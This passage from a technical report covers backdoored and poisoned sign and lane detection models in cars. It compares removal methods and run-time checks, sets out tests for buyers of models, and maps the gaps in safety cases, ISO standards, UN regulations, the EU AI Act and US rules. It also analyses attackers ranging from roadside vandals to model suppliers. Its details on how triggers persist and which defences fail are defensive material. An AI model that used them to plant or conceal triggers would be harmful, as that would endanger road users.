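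1. It picks one sign in a clean image and changes the sign's pixels slightly, until the detector misreads the sign or misses it.
2. It trains the detector to read the altered sign correctly, with an extra penalty that applies only to the boxes on that sign.

The altered signs substitute for the unknown trigger. A backdoored model has already learned to give a particular wrong answer when the trigger is present, and small changes to the pixels tend to produce the same answer.

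The group tested this on three detectors trained on Mapillary signs, with 100 clean images. The figures are medians over the detectors and attacks.

| Treatment | Clean accuracy compared with before | Attack success rate | Misread signs for which the detector also reports the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 105.3% | 72.2% | 35.9% |
| Pruning | 101.8% | 87.0% | 13.2% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 106.6% | 74.7% | 34.8% |
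| FT-SAM, a stronger form of fine-tuning | 93.1% | 65.3% | 42.7% |
| New method, strongest version | 90.5% | 3.7% | 86.1% |
| New method, simpler version | 99.4% | 7.2% | 91.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the detectors better on clean signs but left most of the backdoor in place, so a supplier could truthfully report improved accuracy without having removed the threat. Dunnett and colleagues recommend the strongest version, mainly because it held up better across datasets and with less data. For signs, the simpler version seems better because it gives up almost no accuracy. With only 25 clean images, the attack success rate was 10.8% for the strongest version and 43.3% for a close relative of the simpler one.

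The strongest version of the method reduced misreading attacks to 1.4%, but attacks that make signs disappear only to 25.1%. The method does not address triggers that create a false sign on a blank background. The attackers in these tests had not planned for the method.

The results carried over well to photographs of real stickers on real signs, although the detectors recovered the true class less consistently there. The method needs little compute. A batch of eight images took 1.4 to 6.2 seconds on one high-end GPU, so 30 passes over 100 images would take about 10 to 40 minutes.

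### Removing a backdoor from a lane model

No comparable method exists for lane detection. The lane studies tried the two general remedies, fine-tuning and pruning, but neither removed a backdoor without severely degrading the model.

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* reports that BadLANE's success rate fell by 3.45% after 25 training passes over clean data and by 7.41% after 50, to roughly 87%. A completely failed attack of this type scores about 53% on TuSimple, so around four-fifths of the effect remained. DBALD's success rate on CULane fell from 74.19% to 63.68% after 50 passes. A completely failed attack there scores 32% or less, so between 75% and 86% of the effect remained.

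The BadLANE test used a learning rate of 0.0001. Sha and colleagues found that much larger learning rates removed sign backdoors that small ones did not. A developer might therefore do better with a larger rate on a lane model, provided that clean accuracy recovers.

Pruning removes neurons that seem unimportant on clean images. Both studies pruned a LaneATT model's last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons.

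| Attack | Neurons removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadLANE | 0 | 95.48% | 94.45% |
| BadLANE | 75 | 90.36% | 92.30% |
| BadLANE | 125 | 30.10% | 62.44% |
| BadLANE | 200 | 0% | 6.98% |
| DBALD | 0 | 74.20% | 74.19% |
| DBALD | 400 | 21.19% | 15.87% |

With BadLANE, the model lost the ability to find real lanes before it lost the backdoor. The two-cone attack on SCNN gave a similar result. A successful repair would have raised accuracy on images with the cones towards accuracy on clean images. Removing 200 of 1,024 neurons left both almost unchanged, at 70.3% with the cones and 93.6% on clean images, and removing 400 lowered them to 63.4% and 77.7%.

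Pruning worked better on the US sign detector, where some neurons responded only to the sticker. A lane backdoor makes the network draw the usual lines in a slightly different place, so it probably uses many of the same neurons as normal lane detection.

### Checks while the car is driving

Run-time checks examine each camera image for signs of a trigger. The 2025 survey describes versions of STRIP for object detectors, which add noise or overlays to the image and see whether the detections change. Ordinary detections tend to shift, while those caused by a trigger often stay the same. These checks take time, and a car that processes 20 frames a second has 50 milliseconds for all its work on each frame. Dunnett and colleagues consider one recent check of this kind to need too much computation to run on every input, because it uses two separate searches, each with several passes through the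 detector.

Rejecting a suspicious image also leaves the car without a reading. In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) instead clean the image before it reaches the detector, without access to the model's internals. They report that this works against triggers that hide objects, change their class or create false ones, and that it preserves accuracy on images without triggers. A developer would still have to measure the delay on the car's computer and test whether cleaning also removes small or distant signs.

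### Tests for the buyer of a model

A buyer who receives only a finished model can still put ordinary road objects in front of it and see what changes. The simplest version uses software to add objects to recorded road scenes:

1. Choose perhaps 40 objects that an attacker could leave on a road without attracting attention, such as cones, mud, balloons, delivery riders and sticky notes in many colours.
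2. Add each object to 20 scenes, at the size the camera would see from the distance where the car must act.
3. Run the model on each scene with and without the object, and record the change in the sign's class or the sideways position of the car's own lane, in metres.
4. Run a second model from an unrelated supplier on the same images.

The buyer can use the second model to tell a backdoor from ordinary confusion. If both misread a sign with a note on it, the note is probably covering something important. If only one does, and it gives the same wrong class each time, the buyer has good reason to investigate.

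Testing each object in 20 scenes is enough to catch most usable backdoors. A backdoor that works in 20% of scenes has a 95% chance of working at least once in 14 scenes. For one that works in only 5% of scenes, the same chance would take 59 scenes, but such a backdoor would be of little use to an attacker.

#### Pairs of objects

A trigger can also be a pair of objects, like Han and colleagues' upright and fallen cones. Forty objects make 820 pairs, including pairs of the same kind. If each object can take two poses and ten positions, testing every pair in 20 scenes requires about 6.6 million images. A single computer processing 20 images a second would finish in under four days, so searching pairs is practical for a buyer. Searching arrangements of three would take almost three years. Part of an arrangement is often enough to produce a weaker effect, so the buyer should investigate small,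 consistent shifts in the predicted lane as well as large errors.

#### Real objects

Software-edited images are a reasonable first test, because Dunnett and colleagues' results on digitally pasted stickers closely matched their results on photographs. The buyer should then set up the most suspicious cases on a closed road and drive past them. For signs, the buyer should film each approach from about 60 metres and count it as one success or failure. The note should go at the top of the sign in some runs and at the bottom in others, because Reif and colleagues' green trigger worked only near its trained position.

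For lanes, the buyer should count whole runs, as the BadLANE robot test did. These should include runs on a clean road and runs with the second model.

Tests that use a list of candidate triggers miss triggers that don't resemble any on the list, such as Yao and colleagues' computed pattern or Yuan and colleagues' ultraviolet ink. To search for such triggers, a buyer needs either the model's weights or a supplier willing to run trigger inversion and share the results, including how often the same tool wrongly flags clean models.

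## Placing the risk in a safety case and under vehicle rules

A safety case is a written argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the road. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A manufacturer might claim that its car stops at stop signs, argue that the detector finds nearly all of them and a map supplies most of the rest, and attach the test results as evidence. An assessor then looks for the weakest part of the case.

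The evidence in a safety case often includes a failure rate measured over test miles. This rate is useful for accidental failures but can be badly wrong for a backdoor.

### What test miles can show

If a car drives $n$ miles without a particular kind of failure, the true rate of that failure is, at 95% confidence, below about $3/n$ per mile. After 200 million miles, that is one failure per 67 million miles. For a backdoor, the rate has two parts:

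$$\lambda = t \, s$$

Here $t$ is the number of trigger encounters per mile, and $s$ is the share of those encounters in which the car fails. Test miles limit only the product $ts$. If the trigger turns up by chance once in a billion miles, there is an 82% chance that 200 million test miles never include it, so $s$ could be 100% without anyone seeing a failure. An attacker who puts the object beside a road raises $t$ there to one encounter per passing car, and the measured failure rate no longer applies there.

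The attacker also chooses the place. An ordinary misreading can happen at any junction, and many junctions are empty when a car arrives. An attacker who wants a crash would pick a junction with fast crossing traffic and a poor view.

Redundancy arguments have a similar problem. If two camera models each miss one stop sign in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same sign once in a million. But if the developer trained both on the same poisoned annotations and the trigger fools each of them 90% of the time, both fail in at least 80% of encounters with the trigger. A second model therefore protects against the backdoor only if its training data came from a different source.

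### Claims that allow for an attacker

Nobody has a sound way to estimate how often people will poison driving models, since there are no known cases to count. It seems better for the safety case to suppose that a model has a backdoor and argue about what would follow. The claims might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| No one supplier could alter a few hundred images unnoticed | Second annotations, provenance records | Clean-annotation attacks, or a supplier that keeps its own records |
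| Ordinary roadside objects do not change the model's output | Object tests on recorded scenes and a closed road | A trigger that nobody thought to try |
| The car avoids most crashes when the model is wrong | Closed-loop runs with false readings fed into the software | Runs that cover only easy roads and low speeds |
| The manufacturer can find and replace a bad model quickly | Fleet monitoring, a rehearsed update | No older model that predates the poisoned data |

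Feeding false readings into the software is probably the most useful of these tests for the effort involved, because the tester doesn't need to know the trigger. Sato and colleagues did it with false lane lines in their Toyota Camry test. A manufacturer could do the same with signs by replacing "stop" with "speed limit" in the model's output as the car approaches a junction. If the car stopped safely in all of 59 independent runs, the manufacturer could claim, at 95% confidence, that the car stops safely at least 95% of the time in those conditions. The result would hold for any backdoor that produced the same false reading.

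### Safety standards and security standards

The main engineering standards divide the problem in a way that could leave nobody responsible for a road trigger. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, as when low sun confuses a lane model that is working as designed. In the standard, the part of a scene that sets off such a failure is a "triggering condition", a term that also fits a pair of cones that activates a backdoor. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it doesn't cover a trigger that somebody planted.

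ISO/SAE 21434 is the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it list possible attacks, rate the damage each could do, and rate its feasibility by factors such as the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment required. They also write a cybersecurity case, which is similar to a safety case. The standard covers a car's electronics in general, so a team has to decide for itself to include attacks on the training data. The standard's example scale for safety damage runs up to fatal injury but does not account for the number of cars affected, so a backdoor in one car could get the same score as a backdoor in a million.

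A tester may find that a sticky note makes the model misread a stop sign. This problem falls under ISO 21448 if the model learned it from untampered data, and under ISO/SAE 21434 if an annotator planted it. The danger on the road is the same either way, and the tester can't tell which standard applies until someone has checked the training images. The safety and security teams should therefore share one list of such findings, or each may assume the other is handling them.

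ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, may close some of this gap. It applies to safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles, including driver assistance, and covers undesired behaviour caused by shortcomings in the AI's output. A wrong lane line from a poisoned model would seem to count, whatever caused the error. ISO says the document provides properties for building a "convincing safety assurance claim", and the 2024 draft has a separate clause on data. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It has been listed for revision since February 2026.

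UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, and the EU has required it for all new vehicles since July 2024. A carmaker must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, show how it handles risks from suppliers, and monitor for attacks on cars already sold. The regulation's list of threats includes compromised parts or supplies that allow an attack on the vehicle, which covers a poisoned model from a supplier. However, the approval authority mostly examines the carmaker's processes and would not normally search a lane model for triggers.

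NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary and not specific to cars, but it can make the threat list more concrete. It sorts attackers by what they control, such as the training data, the labels, the model or the source code. An assessor can write the name of a supplier beside each item.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first general rules for systems that do all the driving (Level 3 and above). It already had a regulation on automated lane keeping. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, monitor their cars after release and fit a data recorder. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The January draft also required "a valid Safety Case", according to the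 *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

A competent driver can easily read a stop sign with a sticky note on it, so a car that cannot falls short of that benchmark, whether the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary fault.

The forum issued the rules in two forms. UN Regulation 185 is binding for the EU, Japan and other countries that approve vehicle types before sale. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object, so the regulation will not be in force before the end of January 2027, though UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption. If more than a fifth of the countries object, it will not take effect at all. Global Technical Regulation 26 has nearly the same content, but countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose whether to adopt it. The FIA, the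 international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework".

Assessors will check that a manufacturer's test scenarios cover what is reasonably foreseeable. A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that data poisoning is not reasonably foreseeable, because a UN working group on AI in vehicles included it among 23 risks in an April 2026 draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues such groups' documents. The UK proposed adding poor management of the AI supply chain. The list is still part of a draft reference document, and GlobalAutoRegs gives June 2027 as the target for a formal version.

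One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers report "any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU", where an ECU is one of the car's onboard computers. The earlier wording listed a compromised computer and a manipulated control channel. A model poisoned before installation can give wrong readings while the computer and control channel are both intact, so the broader wording is better, but a manufacturer could still read it as either covering or excluding a poisoned model.

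The UK and its vehicle approval agency have also looked at letting suppliers get approval for a driving system separately from the car. Their paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. Both would be serious if the system had a backdoor, because a carmaker that buys an approved system may never see its training data. Japan has noted that it is difficult to find the cause of an accident when one model does everything from camera to steering. Proposals from this second phase are due by January 2029.

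### How far the EU AI Act reaches cars

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act is the clearest legal text on poisoned training data. It requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate the training data or pre-trained components. It calls these attacks data poisoning and model poisoning, which covers both tampered annotations and tampered components that a developer downloads.

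Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars. The Act treats motor vehicles as products with their own safety laws, and the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* leaves only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 in effect for high-risk systems in such products. Two of these, given in the European Commission's *Article 107* and *Article 109*, require the Commission, not carmakers, to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on poisoning, "into account" when it writes certain later rules on vehicle approval and safety. The Commission will decide how much of Article 15 ends up in those rules.

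Even this applies only to AI that counts as a safety component, a term the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed in July 2026. Its recitals exclude systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience, and the provider determines what a system is meant for. A carmaker could plausibly call a speed-limit icon user assistance and lane centring a convenience. The regulation also postponed the high-risk duties, which start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' post *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

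### The US rule on Chinese and Russian software

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department instead restricted who can supply the software. Its rule bars passenger cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027, so it already affects cars on sale, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows in model year 2030. Automated driving again means Level 3 and above, so the ban on automated-driving software doesn't cover a Level 2 lane model.

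The rule would stop a Chinese supplier from selling a finished Level 3 driving system to an American carmaker, but its effect on data is less clear. If a US company trained its own model on images annotated by a Chinese firm, a lawyer might argue either way about whether that firm had helped develop the software. The rule also exempts open-source software in many cases, and whether that includes freely downloadable model weights is also unclear. The rule would not cover a Chinese or Russian agency that recruited an annotator in a third country.

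The rules differ in whether they reach the Level 2 features that most drivers use.

| Document | Covers Level 2 lane and sign features? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO/SAE 21434 | Yes | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation 155 | Yes | Binding where countries apply it |
| UN Regulation 185 | No | Adopted by the forum, open to objections |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | No | Template for national rules |
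| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Only through later vehicle rules | Duties for AI in products start in August 2028 |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Not for driving software | Software ban applies from model year 2027 |

China has its own mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### How much the risk matters

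The researchers who build these attacks mostly think the danger is real. Doan and colleagues call it credible and serious, and Souly and colleagues argue that poisoning may be easier than people had assumed because an attacker needs so few samples. Reese and colleagues add that nobody can be sure of having removed a backdoor. The US Commerce Department justified its rule partly by the danger that a hostile state could manipulate many cars at once, though it was concerned with connected software, not training images.

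The opposing argument is that backdoors take more effort than simpler attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* makes the best-known version of this argument, about adversarial stickers. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign down or cover it, with no knowledge of machine learning. The argument is stronger against backdoors because, as NIST notes, the attacker needs control of both the training data and what the model later sees. In a road test that supports the argument for lanes, Jing and colleagues sent a Tesla into the oncoming lane with a few stickers on the tarmac and no access to its training.

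The sceptical case seems right for an attacker who wants one crash, but it's weaker for one who wants to avoid notice. A missing stop sign endangers every driver and someone will probably report it, whereas a sticky note affects only cars with the tampered model and people are unlikely to see it as sabotage. A backdoor adds less for lanes, because the stickers that misled the Tesla were also inconspicuous. It could add more if carmakers get better at resisting adversarial patterns, since Wang and colleagues found that stickers for hiding signs mostly failed on commercial cars.

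The attack's scale is also limited because the attacker has to put an object at each site. If 20,000 vehicles pass a junction each day, 2% of them run the tampered model and the trigger works half the time, the backdoor causes 200 misreadings a day. Pulling down the sign would affect all 20,000 vehicles. The backdoor does let the attacker use the same method against one maker's cars wherever they drive. A trigger that is already common on roads needs no placing, but it exposes the fault early.

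### One saboteur, or a supplier with a fleet

Much of the disagreement comes from imagining different attackers, and the controls that work against one may do nothing about another.

| | Vandal at the roadside | Insider at an annotation firm | Model supplier, or a state acting through one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can tamper with | Signs and road surface | Perhaps a few hundred images | The whole training run |
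| Easier way to do harm | None needed | Vandalism | Malicious code in a software update |
| Controls that help | Maps, sign memory, watching crossing traffic | Second annotation at another firm, provenance records | Retraining from weights of known origin, object tests, a second model from an unrelated supplier |
| Controls that don't | Anything done to the training data | Signatures on the finished model | The supplier's own records, hashes and test results |

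The cheapest protection against an insider is to spread the annotation work so that no one person handles many images of the same kind of scene. The attack is also a poor choice for an insider with a grudge against one company, because they can't know whether the poisoned images made it into the final training set or whether the backdoor survived retraining.

A supplier has none of these problems, because it can test the backdoor before delivery. But it has no obvious reason to use one if its code already runs in the car, because a hidden instruction in an update could reach every vehicle without anybody visiting a road. A backdoor makes more sense if the carmaker inspects the supplier's code carefully but accepts the weights without checking them. Carmakers that tighten code review should therefore also tighten their checks on weights. The purchase contract can help by giving the carmaker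 the weights, the training history and the right to run its own tests.

A state can also recruit an insider. The carmaker then faces a patient annotator with technical help, possibly one at each of several firms. Second annotation still works unless the state controls both annotators, which is a reason to choose the second firm at random for each batch.

An attack on many cars is easier to notice than an attack on one. If ordinary errors run at 1%, about four of the 400 affected cars at the example junction would misread the sign on a normal day, compared with 200 when the trigger is in place. A manufacturer that compares its cars' readings of the same sign could see the change within hours, and much more clearly than from any single car's recording. The UN rules will require monitoring after release only for Level 3 and above, so monitoring of Level 2 cars depends largely on Regulation 155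 and on what data the manufacturer chooses to collect.

Monitoring would not protect the first car to reach a trigger, but it would limit how many later cars the trigger affects if the manufacturer can send out a clean model quickly. An older version may not be clean if the developer trained it on the same poisoned images, so the manufacturer needs records of which data went into each release.
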